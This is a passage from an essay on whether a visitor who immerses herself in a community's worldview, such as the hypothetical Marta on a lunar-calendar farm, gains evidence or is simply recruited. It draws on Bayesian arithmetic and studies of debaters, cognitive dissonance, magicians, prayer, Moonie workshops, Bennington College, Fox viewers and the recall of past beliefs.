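| Converts if true | Converts if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence after converting | Credence after not converting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 4.7% |

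In both cases the average of the possible results, weighted by probability, is 10%. The percentages are invented, and real conversion rates would have to come from studies of converts. But the arithmetic shows that a community's success in persuading visitors is weak evidence of whether it is right. Immersion converts 51% of newcomers overall in the first row and only 15% in the second, yet a conversion is much better evidence in the second. LSQ, the extreme case, convinces everyone whether or not they can fly, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and being convinced by it is no evidence that one can fly.

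The convert may feel 95% sure and find 11.8% absurd. She can reasonably object that she knows more than the fact that she converted. If an argument persuaded her, or she watched a well-run trial, she should weigh that evidence on its own merits, but she shouldn't also count her conversion to the extent that this evidence caused it. If she can find no evidence about the view other than her conversion, 11.8% is the better guide.

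Marta arrived at the farm with a credence of 0.02 that the calendar worked and left with a credence of 0.5. Her change of mind alone would justify this increase only if a visitor like her were 49 times as likely to leave half convinced when the calendar works as when it doesn't. With the probabilities in the first row of the table, her credence should have risen to about 0.024.

Other people's conversions can add to the evidence, and they count for more if they are independent. If ten visitors out of ten converted separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, which would raise a 10% credence to about 41%. Ten visitors who heard the same talk would count for much less. Anyone who counts the converts must also count the visitors who went home unconvinced.

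The hardest number to estimate is how many people a worldview would convert if it were false, since nobody can observe the same worldview both true and false. Garber's list of regimens provides a rough way to estimate it. Catholics and Muslims disagree about whether Jesus was divine, so they can't both be right. If a parish and a mosque each converted about half of the people who joined them on Pascal's advice, at least one of them would be converting about half its recruits to a mistaken view of Jesus. A new Catholic who knew this would need a specific reason to think her parish would have converted fewer people if its teaching had been false.

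## Whether practising or arguing for a view produces belief in it

Organisers of debating tournaments assign sides by lot, so researchers can measure how much arguing for a view changes people's beliefs, whether or not the view is true. Experiments on arguing can therefore detect unwarranted belief change much better than the memoirs of fieldworkers and converts. Experiments on practices such as the rituals Pascal recommended are rarer and measure different things.

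### Debaters who draw their side by lot

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online during the Covid pandemic. In each round the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for fifteen minutes without looking anything up, and debated for about an hour. They answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and right after each debate ended.

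For some questions, debaters estimated the probability of a factual statement that would help one side's case if true. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Before the debaters knew their motions or sides, those who would argue for a motion and those who would argue against it gave the same answers on average. After fifteen minutes of preparation, those arguing for a motion gave answers 7.2 percentage points more favourable to it than those arguing against it.

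Debaters also estimated the probability that the proposing side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Their own debate was excluded so that the estimate would reflect the strength of the case and not their own skill. The gap between the two sides' estimates was 5.9 points. Debaters also divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The side they had drawn made no clear difference to their giving before the debate, and only a small one afterwards.

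The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Because the two sides moved in opposite directions, each debater moved less than the gap suggests. If both sides moved equally, the average debater's factual beliefs moved by about 3.5 points.

A move from 50% to 53.5% multiplies the odds of a claim by about 1.15. If one talk on an open day multiplied Marta's odds by the same amount, it would have raised her credence in the lunar calendar from 0.02 to about 0.023. She would have needed about 28 such talks to reach 0.5, even if each had its full effect and none of it wore off. The tournaments can't show whether effects build up, because the debaters argued a new motion in every round.

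Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did little to close the gaps between opposing debaters. The gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points after the debate. At the online tournaments, the only ones that repeated the confidence question, the gap in confidence went from 6.9 points to 7.9. Both changes could easily be due to chance, although the study might also have missed a modest narrowing. The debaters had been listening, since they could think of 3.5 arguments for the other side on average, up from 2.8. Over the same hour, the difference in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters fell from 4.6 points to 1.4. Hearing both sides seems to have reduced the political disagreement that debaters arrived with, but not the disagreement between the two sides of the debate, which they still gained status by maintaining.

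Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize for accurate answers at the online tournaments, setting it at either 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was about 8 points at either prize, so the debaters probably weren't just giving answers that suited their role. The gap in confidence was 9 points with the small prize and 5 with the large one, but this difference was not statistically significant. They call the effects robust to the tenfold increase, which is fair in the sense that the larger prize did not remove them, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial reduction.

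Part of the explanation is that people who prepare one side of a case collect more arguments for it. On average, the debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently didn't allow for this when they judged the motion. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, so listing the opposing arguments might be only a partial remedy.

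The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median number of years in debating, compared with 10 among the rest, but the more experienced debaters' confidence shifted just as much. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked the online tournaments' judges to predict these effects, the judges came close on confidence and somewhat overestimated the gap in factual beliefs.

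### Writing against one's own view

Earlier laboratory experiments had mostly found larger effects. Schwardmann and colleagues put the average effect in seven earlier studies at 0.87 standard deviations, nearly five times the average across their own three measures. They suggest the difference may arise because journals favour striking results, and because experimenters may choose topics on which people change their minds easily.

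In the most famous of the older experiments, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), Stanford students spent an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, actually a student he had hired, that the tasks were fun. An interviewer later asked everyone to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not told anyone the tasks were fun, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

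Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts that conflict. A student with $20 could tell himself that he had lied for the money. A student with $1 had a poorer excuse, so he reduced the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable. If this is right, Marta was in more danger giving her talks for free than if the farmers had paid her well.

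But the experiment had only 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded the results of 11 others, 7 of them from the $1 group. Two of the seven had told the hired student the truth. Dropping people who refuse to lie can leave a group whose opinions are easier to change.

Later researchers usually varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own view and reminded only some of them that they were free to refuse. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of experiment in 39 laboratories, which recruited 4,898 people. They based it on a 1983 study that had ten people in each group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

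In nearly all the laboratories, students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising tuition fees, which most of them strongly opposed. The experimenter reminded one group that writing was voluntary and told another to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, instead suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone then rated their support for the fee increase from 1 to 9.

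Choice did not have the expected effect. Support for the increase averaged 2.60 among students who had felt free to refuse and 2.66 among those who had been instructed to write. The effect of writing in favour of the increase did hold, as support averaged only 2.14 among students who had written about other policies, 0.26 of a standard deviation below the group that wrote in favour by choice.

Most of the laboratories had also asked students for their opinion at least a week earlier, which was useful because people remember their former views poorly. Support had risen by 1.00 point among students who chose to write in favour of higher fees and by 0.47 among those who wrote about something else, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The average student who wrote in favour still firmly opposed higher fees afterwards.

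Defenders of the theory objected that the group without a choice had rated its freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, so its members might have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies had reported higher ratings for such groups, and that researchers had still counted those results as support for the theory. They also found that half of the earlier experiments had fewer than about 14 people per group. They don't claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance, and the replication didn't repeat the comparison between $1 and $20. But it doesn't support the idea that people who choose to argue for a view are more likely to come to believe it than people who are made to.

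It is less clear why writing had any effect. Students who argued for higher fees reported more inner conflict than those who wrote about something else. But among those who had chosen to write in favour, the more conflicted ones ended up less favourable to the increase, the opposite of what we would expect if they had changed their minds to relieve discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. This would fit earlier experiments by Janis and King, described by Festinger and Carlsmith, in which people who improvised a speech against their own opinion moved further towards the speech's position than people who heard the speech or read out a prepared text. Marta was also improvising, since she wrote her own talks.

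If the reasons caused the change, some of it may have been learning. A student who had never considered what fees pay for might have thought of a good argument. Unlike the debates, this experiment can't show that the writers would have moved just as far the other way, because all the essays on fees argued for the same side.

### Interpretive drift among London magicians

Luhrmann's fieldwork among London's magicians in the 1980s began as a study of belief. In Tresch and Luhrmann's *Talking to spirits and other anthropotechnical things*, she recalls expecting the magicians to give her reasons for their beliefs. Instead they described their experiences of feeling power run through their veins and sensing gods and spirits near them. They also said that anyone who wanted to understand magic had to practise it.

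Luhrmann used the term "interpretive drift" for the change she saw in newcomers, who gradually came to interpret events differently as they took part in a practice. In Honkasalo's *Interview with Tanya Luhrmann* (2017), she explains that they learned astrology, tarot and kabbalah, a Jewish mystical tradition that many magicians had adopted, and that these gave them ready-made ways to interpret events. One woman performed a ritual about the sea, and people around her were tearful and emotional all week. She had learned to connect the sea with emotion, so she decided that the ritual had worked. But she linked the ritual to their emotions only afterwards, and a week of quarrels or unusual calm might have suited the sea just as well.

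Practice also changed what newcomers felt. In an exercise called path working, a leader told a story while the others tried to imagine seeing, hearing and feeling what it described. Luhrmann concentrated hard at one such session early in her fieldwork and left feeling that what she had imagined was somehow more than imagination. A newcomer who feels this has a new experience to interpret, and by then she can draw on the magicians' interpretations.

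The magicians still had to reconcile magic with their other beliefs. Some were scientists or software engineers, and they looked for a philosophy or an identity that would let them keep both. By the time people were comfortable in a group, they had complicated ideas about whether magic was real, but they worried more about who had brought the chicken for the feast. Someone's beliefs can apparently change a great deal, little by little, without her ever weighing the evidence and deciding.

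Luhrmann herself moved a little toward belief in magic. Practitioners had warned her not to wear a watch to a ritual, because it would stop. One day, while out running, she replayed a recent ritual in her mind and felt the magic moving through her body, and her watch stopped. She ran home excited and wrote in her notes, "Wow, maybe this stuff works!" She also wrote that experiences like this lead people to believe in magic.

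The stopped watch is weaker evidence for magic than it can look. A watch is very unlikely to stop on any particular occasion, but Luhrmann spent many hours on magic and would probably have noticed any of the many coincidences that magicians talk about. The chance that at least one would happen during her fieldwork was much higher, whether or not magic works. Without the warning, she might have thought only that the watch needed repair.

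Another time, when she had been reading a book about Arthurian England, she woke early and saw six druids by the window. She now describes this as a hypnopompic experience, a dream that continues as a person wakes up.

Luhrmann did not come to believe in magic as an outside force, and says that even in the moment she did not assume it existed independently of her. But her theory of religion did change. In *The anthropology of mind* (Luhrmann and Fortier, 2017), she says she had expected to explain magic entirely through stories and interpretation, and that having an unusual experience herself convinced her this was not enough. She doesn't consider first-hand experience essential for understanding other people, but thinks it gives an insight that nothing else can.

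This change of mind looks like learning, because seeing druids was good evidence that a sane, sceptical person can see such things after enough practice, even though it was poor evidence about druids. But this is one person's account, and she gave these interviews decades later. The fieldwork also couldn't show how much the practice itself contributed, because people with vivid imaginations may be more likely to take up magic.

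### A month of imaginative prayer

Luhrmann later heard something similar in American evangelical churches. According to Big Questions Online's *What Happens When We Pray?*, newcomers told her that God didn't talk to them. After some months, a few said they could recognise his voice as they would their mother's on the phone. When she presented such observations to doctors and psychologists in Chicago, they told her she had anecdotes, not data, so she set up a randomised trial.

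*Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation* (Luhrmann and Morgain, 2012) describes the trial and analyses its interviews. The researchers recruited people mainly through notices in the bulletins of four churches near San Francisco, and randomly assigned 56 of them to a month of imaginative prayer and 48 to a month of lectures on the Gospels. The prayer group listened to half-hour recordings of a Bible passage followed by instructions to enter the scene with all their senses. In the 23rd psalm, for example, they were to look at the shepherd's face, smell the grass and pause to talk with him. The lecture group heard half-hour lectures on how each Gospel writer portrayed Jesus, and most enjoyed them.

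After the month, people in the prayer group reported sharper mental images than those who had heard the lectures. They also did better on a computer task that required mental images and on one that involved spotting letters as they flashed past. In interviews they described more unusual sensory experiences and more intense spiritual ones. Elsewhere, Luhrmann says that God came to seem more present to them and more like a person.

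The trial is good evidence that practice changes experience, because both groups came from the same churches and had recordings about the Bible to listen to for a month. Personality also mattered. According to Honkasalo's interview, people who scored high on absorption, a tendency to become caught up in what one imagines, were more likely to report hearing God's voice or having other vivid spiritual experiences.

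Some of the reports may reflect what participants thought they were supposed to feel. They had answered an advertisement for those "interested in spiritual transformation", and the prayer group's instructions said that this kind of prayer would bring scripture alive. The results of the letter-spotting task are harder to explain this way, but that task measures attention and has little to do with religion.

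The trial did not test whether prayer produces belief in God, because its participants were churchgoers who mostly expected God to be present when they prayed. To find out whether the practice would persuade unbelievers, researchers would have to recruit some and ask them, before and after, how likely they thought it was that God exists.

Vivid experiences could still lead to belief later, and they would be weak grounds for it. In their conversation, Tresch and Luhrmann compare the evangelicals' technique with those of magicians, shamans, some Kabbalists and Sufis, who all picture an invisible being and talk with it until it seems to be there. People can produce this feeling for a pagan goddess or for the Christian God, so it is little evidence for either. The same problem arises with Garber's regimens for different faiths. A believer could answer that a musician also has to train her ear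 before she can hear intervals that are really there. But other people can check the musician's hearing with an instrument, and the trial had no comparable way to check whose voice people had heard.

### Trying on a view in order to understand it

These experiments measured quite different outcomes, and none of them followed people for long.

| Study | What people did | What changed | Last measurement |
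|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Argued a side they had drawn by lot | Estimates of facts, confidence in the case and, slightly, charitable giving | The next day for facts, straight after the debate for the rest |
| Festinger and Carlsmith | Told a stranger that dull tasks were fun | How enjoyable they said the tasks were | Same session |
| Vaidis and colleagues | Wrote in favour of a policy most of them opposed | Support for the policy | Straight after writing |
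| Luhrmann and Morgain | Prayed with the imagination | Mental imagery and spiritual experience | After the month of prayer |

Only the debating study measured credences in claims that were plainly true or false. At the online tournaments, about 80% of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day, but the tournaments lasted only two days. These experiments don't show whether someone who argues for a view still leans towards it months later.

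The debaters' and students' opinions shifted even though they knew they were playing a part. The debaters had watched the organisers assign the sides by lot, and the students' instructions asked for arguments "whatever one's personal opinion". Someone who tries on a view to understand it also knows she is playing a part, so these results suggest that bracketing the question of its truth wouldn't fully protect her. However, no experimenter compared people told to keep that question open with people given no such instruction.

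Marta's aim may protect her more. Debaters look for arguments that will help them win. A person who only wants to understand a view doesn't need to persuade anybody, and can ask where it is weak as well as why people hold it. Schwardmann and colleagues accept that their results may not apply where people are trying to reach agreement. By this standard, Marta's talks to visitors were riskier than her conversations with the farmers about why they trusted the moon.

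Marta's sowing notebook was more like the prayer recordings, because both trained attention daily. But the people who prayed already shared the worldview they were practising, and Marta did not. In Luhrmann's own fieldwork, which is a closer match, practice changed her experience a good deal without making her a magician. To show whether she was typical, researchers would need many more such people, with a record of their credences from before they began.

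None of the experiments let participants form months-long friendships with people who held the view, whereas Marta had supper with the farmers every night. The debaters went home after a weekend, and the students wrote alone in cubicles.

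## How often living among believers converts people

New religious movements offered recruits a household of believing friends, which no one in those experiments gained. In the 1970s, many parents and journalists thought this offer was almost irresistible. They worried most about the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded and whose members the press called Moonies. Researchers have no count of fieldworkers who converted, but they did count the guests at Moonie workshops.

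### Guests at a weekend workshop

The British sociologist Eileen Barker became curious about the Church after it invited her to a conference in London, where Ninian Smart, the scholar who proposed methodological agnosticism, asked her in a whisper whether their young hosts were "the brainwashed Moonbeams". Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that she needed about two years to arrange a study on her own terms, with independent funding and a list of all the British members. She interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979.

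According to *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of Barker's book, the hosts never left guests alone, smothered them with affection, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important information about the Church. But Barker found no evidence that the Church kidnapped, confined or coerced anyone. Iannaccone (2006), in *The Market for Martyrs*, adds that there was little chanting and that guests got enough sleep and could leave when they liked.

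Most of them did leave.

| Stage | Share of workshop guests |
|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop in 1979 | 100% |
| Joined for more than a week | 8–10% |
| Were full-time members a year later | 5% |
| Were members two years later | about 4% |

Accounts of the second stage differ. Sexton gives 10%, while *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, a collection of excerpts from the research, includes a passage that cites 8% from a later book by Barker. Iannaccone says only that "fewer than 25 percent" joined for more than a week, which is much looser than Barker's statement that 90% did not join. All agree that few people remained after two years.

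The rate also depends on which people are counted. Workshop guests had already met a member, listened to him and agreed to give up a weekend. Iannaccone reports that fewer than one in 200 of all the people who visited one of the Church's centres belonged to the movement two years later. Of those who joined, somewhat under half stayed for two years.

Opponents of the Church replied that 4% was remarkable because these people had become full-time missionaries. They compared it with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went home to their families and jobs. The Church did ask for more, but someone who gives up a weekend has usually shown more interest than someone sitting in a stadium, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure the recruiters' skill.

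Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, did a similar study of 104 workshop guests in the United States at about the same time. About seven in ten left after the first two days, and nine of the 104 joined. Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers, which makes it less likely that the London recruiters were unusually bad at recruiting. However, both researchers studied the same church, and its camp at Boonville in California had a reputation for being more effective than the rest.

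Barker later found that a large majority of the first cohort of members' children had also left the movement. They hadn't chosen to live among believers, but had done so for far longer than any workshop guest.

### Influence and selection among the guests

A joining rate of 10% could result from influence, where the workshop changed people's minds, or from selection, where the people who came and stayed were already inclined towards something like the Church. Usually both contribute. Hardly any of the guests who joined would have become Moonies without meeting one, so the contact must have influenced them, but it may have had little effect on anyone who wasn't looking for a new way of life.

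Barker could look for signs of selection because she had also questioned people who did not join. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists Barker's samples as 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. Barker asked respondents what their ideals in life had been when they met the Church. The answer that best separated members from the others was "'Something' but did not know what". Members had also tended to go through a dip in happiness and self-confidence later in life than usual. They did not stand out as especially suggestible.

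Other evidence on the converts' state of mind is mixed. *Religious Movements*, a research review by Barker (1986), found little support in psychological tests for the idea that converts were abnormally weak or pathetic. But *The "Moonies"*, a questionnaire study of 237 members of the Church, found that their well-being was below the average for people of the same age and sex. The members also reported much more distress before their conversion than after it.

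Distress may well have made some converts readier to join. But they described it after joining, when they had a reason to see their old lives as unhappy. Barker notes that people's accounts of conversion become more selective with time, and McKinnon argues that converts rework their life stories more sharply than most people do. Former members' accounts can mislead in the other direction. Those who had gone through "deprogramming", in which someone hired by their parents held them captive until they renounced the faith, condemned their movements much more harshly than those who had left by themselves.

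To separate influence from selection, a researcher would have had to admit a random half of the applicants and follow both groups. The 10% figure covers only people who accepted a missionary's invitation. The chance that a weekend with Moonies would convert a person picked at random was presumably much lower.

### Friendship before belief

The best-known account of how people came to join is older than Barker's and concerns the same church. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark describe a group on the American West Coast gathered by a Korean missionary they call Miss Lee. The group was tiny when they met it and had 21 converts by mid-1963.

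They proposed that a convert has to meet seven conditions. Before he encounters the group, he feels a strong and lasting tension in his life, tends to understand problems in religious terms, and already thinks of himself as a religious seeker. He then meets the group at a turning point, for instance after failing at college or moving to a strange town. He forms a bond of affection with at least one member, and his ties to people outside the group are weak or break down. Someone who meets these six conditions may sincerely profess the belief. To become a "total convert", who gives the group his time and money, he also needs intensive contact with its members, such as living with them.

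In several cases, the person had already formed a strong friendship while still doubting the doctrine. Miss Lee recalled that when she joined Moon's followers in Korea, she felt wonderfully alive in their company but "could not agree with the message intellectually". Lester, a graduate student and the most intellectual of her American converts, turned his life over to her some weeks before he could reconcile her teaching with his reason. He told an observer that because she kept answering his questions, he was beginning to close the holes he had found. Lofland and Stark wrote that conversion amounted to "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

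Iannaccone, who drew partly on unpublished work with Stark, reports that the missionary won no converts when she relied on lectures, press releases and, later, radio spots instead of friendship. Her first three converts were housewives, next-door neighbors who had befriended her. Some of their husbands followed, and then the husbands' friends from work. Many other people spent time with the group and took a real interest in its ideas but didn't join, and nearly all of them had close ties to people who disapproved.

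If this is right, it casts doubt on the converts' reasons, because Miss Lee would have been just as good a friend whether or not her doctrine was true. The doctrine also included a prediction that God would restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. This didn't happen, so on this point at least the friendships had led people to a false belief. Lester's questions are some evidence that he was also thinking the doctrine through, but he put them to the person he most wanted to agree with, after he had already committed himself.

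Later researchers kept the model's emphasis on friendships but rejected much of the rest. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested it on Nichiren Shoshu, an American Buddhist movement, and found little support for the model as a whole. Bonds of affection and intensive contact had the most support. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies and singled out the same two conditions. They found that some of the others applied only in certain kinds of group. According to Breschel, Lofland maintained that he and Stark had meant the model as an example of how to explain conversion to one movement and did not claim that it covered others.

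It is doubtful even that people must be seekers to convert. In 1965 Lofland and Stark reported that all the converts had been searching for religious answers. Iannaccone, writing about the same movement, says that most converts were not actively searching and had only loose ties to any religion. After converting, people may be inclined to say that they had been searching.

The original study has a more basic weakness as a guide to risk. Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the 21 converts, and all 15 met all seven conditions. But they collected far less information about people who had known the group well and never joined. If every convert had a friend in the group, friendship may be necessary for conversion, but the share of members' friends who convert could still be one in two or one in fifty. Friendship also partly reflects selection, since people drawn to a group's ideas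 tend to seek out its members.

Membership counts can also mislead. Snow and Machalek (1983) object to treating every member of a religious group as a convert, because people belong in different ways and with different degrees of commitment. Sexton reports that 18% of American Moonies learned only after joining that the church was Moon's, so they can hardly have joined because they believed he was the Messiah. It is just as easy to undercount changes in belief, since a guest who went home half persuaded would appear in Barker's figures as one of the 90%.

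### Four years at Bennington College

Bennington, a small women's college in Vermont, opened in 1932. Most of its students came from wealthy, conservative families, while its teachers mostly supported President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The college was not trying to recruit anyone to a political party. Theodore Newcomb, a psychologist who taught there, measured the students' political attitudes each year and published the results in *Personality and Social Change* (1943).

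Newcomb asked the students whom they supported in the 1936 presidential election, in which Roosevelt ran against the Republican Alf Landon and Socialist and Communist candidates. For comparison, 521 students at Vassar, another women's college, voted in a poll that October, fewer than half of the student body (*October 17, 1936*, 1936).

| Students | Landon | Roosevelt | Socialist or Communist |
|---|---|---|---|
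| Bennington, first year | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Bennington, second year | 43% | 43% | 15% |
| Bennington, third and fourth years | 15% | 54% | 30% |
| Vassar, all years | 66% | 24% | 10% |

Selection probably does not explain why Bennington's older students were less conservative than its younger ones. At least 60% of the parents in every year group preferred Landon, so the older students had moved much further from their families. Newcomb also tested many of the same women repeatedly and saw their attitudes change, which conservatives dropping out would not explain. Bennington's first-year students voted much like the students at Vassar, which suggests that the college had not simply attracted young radicals. Going to college did not turn all privileged young women into Democrats in 1936. In a second poll, 905 Vassar students again favoured Landon by two to one.

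The Bennington figures are far larger than anything Barker found, for good reasons. The students lived in the community for up to four years. Agreeing with it caused them little trouble beyond some arguments at home, because they could vote for Roosevelt without giving up a career or a family. The view was also common outside their own circle. Vassar's page reports a national poll of more than 80,000 students in which Roosevelt narrowly beat Landon.

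Newcomb thought that status explained much of the change. The students whom others admired and chose to represent the college were mostly among the less conservative, so a newcomer who wanted their regard had a reason to become less conservative too. Those who stayed conservative were often closely attached to their parents or took little part in college life. Lofland and Stark later found a similar pattern, in which friends inside the group encouraged conversion and ties outside it discouraged it. Belief changes driven by status and social ties would count as recruitment.

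Some of the change surely came from learning. The teachers wanted to acquaint sheltered students with the Depression, and a young woman who had never met an unemployed man could learn a good deal about unemployment in four years. Newcomb's figures don't show how much of the change came from what the students learned and how much from whom they wanted to impress. Comparison with a college that had equally good courses and equally admired but conservative seniors would have helped to show which mattered more, but Vassar's poll gives no information about the teaching there.

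The change lasted. When Newcomb and his colleagues went back to the graduates around 1960, about 60% had preferred John F. Kennedy to Richard Nixon, although most women of their wealth and background favoured Nixon. In a further follow-up, *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991), Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb reported that the Bennington women, by then mostly in their sixties and seventies, had preferred the Democrat Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan by roughly three to one in 1984. Other educated women of their age leaned heavily towards Reagan.

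Newcomb thought the women's new opinions lasted partly because many of them had married men and made friends who shared their politics. College had changed their opinions first, and their choice of company then helped to preserve the change. A graduate who went back to a conservative town and had a conservative husband was more likely to revert to her old opinions.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

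David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two American political scientists, addressed the problem of selection with a randomized experiment, reported in *The manifold effects of partisan media on viewers' beliefs and attitudes* (2022). From 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, they chose about 40% at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of its more liberal rival CNN during September 2020. They used regular quizzes to check that these viewers were watching.

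After the month, those who had watched CNN were about 5 percentage points more likely than the other group to believe that people could suffer from long Covid, and about 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. They were 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden became president. They were also more likely to say that Fox News would not report it if Donald Trump did something bad, but few of them changed parties.

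Because the offer was made at random, the differences must be due to the switch and not to the sort of person who prefers CNN. Volunteers for such a study may be more open to other channels than the average Fox viewer, so the effect on other viewers could be smaller, but this doesn't cast doubt on the effect found among the volunteers.

A good part of the change seems to have been learning. Long Covid exists, and CNN was devoting much more time to the pandemic than Fox, which concentrated on violent protests. Viewers who had seen only one selection of the news now saw another. But CNN also chooses what to cover. Someone who hears about protests every evening will come to think them more important than someone who doesn't, whichever of them is right. People moving from CNN to Fox might well have shifted in the other direction for the same reason.

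When Broockman and Kalla surveyed the viewers again about two months later, most of the effects had faded. By then the payments had stopped and the viewers had largely gone back to Fox. Almost nobody kept watching CNN long enough to provide a comparison, so it isn't clear whether the viewers forgot what they had seen or Fox persuaded them back. Unlike the Bennington women, who left with new friends as well as new opinions, the Fox viewers had watched CNN at home, among the same people as before.

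### The risk for a visitor who means to leave

Nobody has measured how often people convert when they visit a community to understand it and intend to go home. The nearest figure comes from Barker, who found that about 4% of the guests at a recruiting workshop were members two years later. Those guests included people with no settled plans and few ties elsewhere. A visitor with a job, a return date and friends who think the view is mistaken probably has a lower chance of converting than that after a weekend, and probably after a week or two as well. Barker spent much longer in the Church's centres and never joined, although her critics accused her of being a Moonie.

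The Bennington figures show that over a stay of months or years, most members of a group can change their minds if the community rewards the new opinion and holding it causes them little trouble. Marta's six months on the farm fall somewhere between that case and a short stay. The growers did not press her to join anything, and she had an institute and friends to go back to, but believing in the lunar calendar would have caused her very little trouble while she was there. It might have caused her a good deal at the institute, so she may have been more likely to adopt the belief in her fourth month on the farm than in the month after she got home.

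Most visitors are more likely to undergo a change too small to count as conversion. Suppose that 100 people visit a religious community, each with a credence of 0.02 in its teaching. Four convert and reach 0.95, while the other 96 go home at 0.06. The 96 have gained 0.04 each, or 3.84 in total, and the four converts have gained 0.93 each, or 3.72 in total. Slightly more than half of the total change has therefore occurred in the visitors who did not convert, whom a sociologist counting members would report as having resisted.

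These numbers are invented, and real visitors might move the other way. A guest who felt smothered by her hosts could leave thinking worse of their religion, and a few such guests would cancel out the drift of many others in an average. Barker's counts fit either case, because they record only what people joined. A count of how many of Broockman and Kalla's viewers had left their party would have made them look just as resistant, although their answers to some questions had moved by more than ten points in a month.

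## How to tell learning from recruitment

A visitor whose credence has risen from 0.02 to 0.06 can't ask whether the rise was warranted unless she knows it happened. Marta had called planting by the moon a superstition in front of colleagues who would have reminded her. Most people have no such reminder, and experiments suggest that after changing their minds they often think they held the new opinion all along.

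### Remembering an opinion one used to hold

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment published in 1973 by the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman. High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, students who agreed about busing met in groups of three. A fourth student, working for the researchers, joined each group and argued persistently for the other side. Opponents of busing became much less opposed to it, and most of its supporters turned against it.

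The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that they had the answers on file and would check. Students in a control group remembered accurately. The former supporters recalled, on average, that they had been against busing, and recalled being more strongly against it than the original opponents did. None of the students who had joined a discussion said it had changed their position.

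In *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean suggests that the results were so dramatic partly because the students didn't know anyone was trying to change their minds. He also thinks people would remember a long-held or highly emotional opinion better. Someone who enters a rival worldview on purpose knows the risk and often already has a firm opinion, so she may do better than these students.

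Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured the effect more precisely. At the start of term, American students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only those with fairly firm opinions, 128 for one experiment and 117 for another. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read an article on the research, about 1,900 words long, that argued for a randomly chosen side. The students then rated their belief again and tried to circle their original rating.

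In the table, 1 means complete conviction on the side a student started on, and 5 means being unsure.

| Experiment and article | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing article | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, agreeing article | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, opposing article | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, agreeing article | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

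Students who read an opposing article changed their ratings by about 1.8 points but remembered a change of only 0.4. The article caused only part of this, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Even students who read an article they agreed with recalled their original ratings as 0.4 points milder than they were. Allowing for that, students still failed to notice roughly two-thirds of the change the opposing article produced. Those who remembered the article better were no better at remembering their earlier views.

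Wolfe and Williams draw on a theory by the psychologist Michael Ross, who proposed that people reconstruct a past opinion from their present one. They start from what they think now and ask whether they have probably changed. Most people assume their opinions are stable, so they underestimate the change. If Ross is right, a convert whose new friends all talk about how blind they used to be could make the opposite mistake and remember more change than there was.

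The students had read about research, so some of them may have learned something and then forgotten that they ever thought otherwise. Failing to notice a change is therefore no sign that it was unwarranted. But people can't examine the cause of a change they don't know about.

### The feeling that everything makes sense

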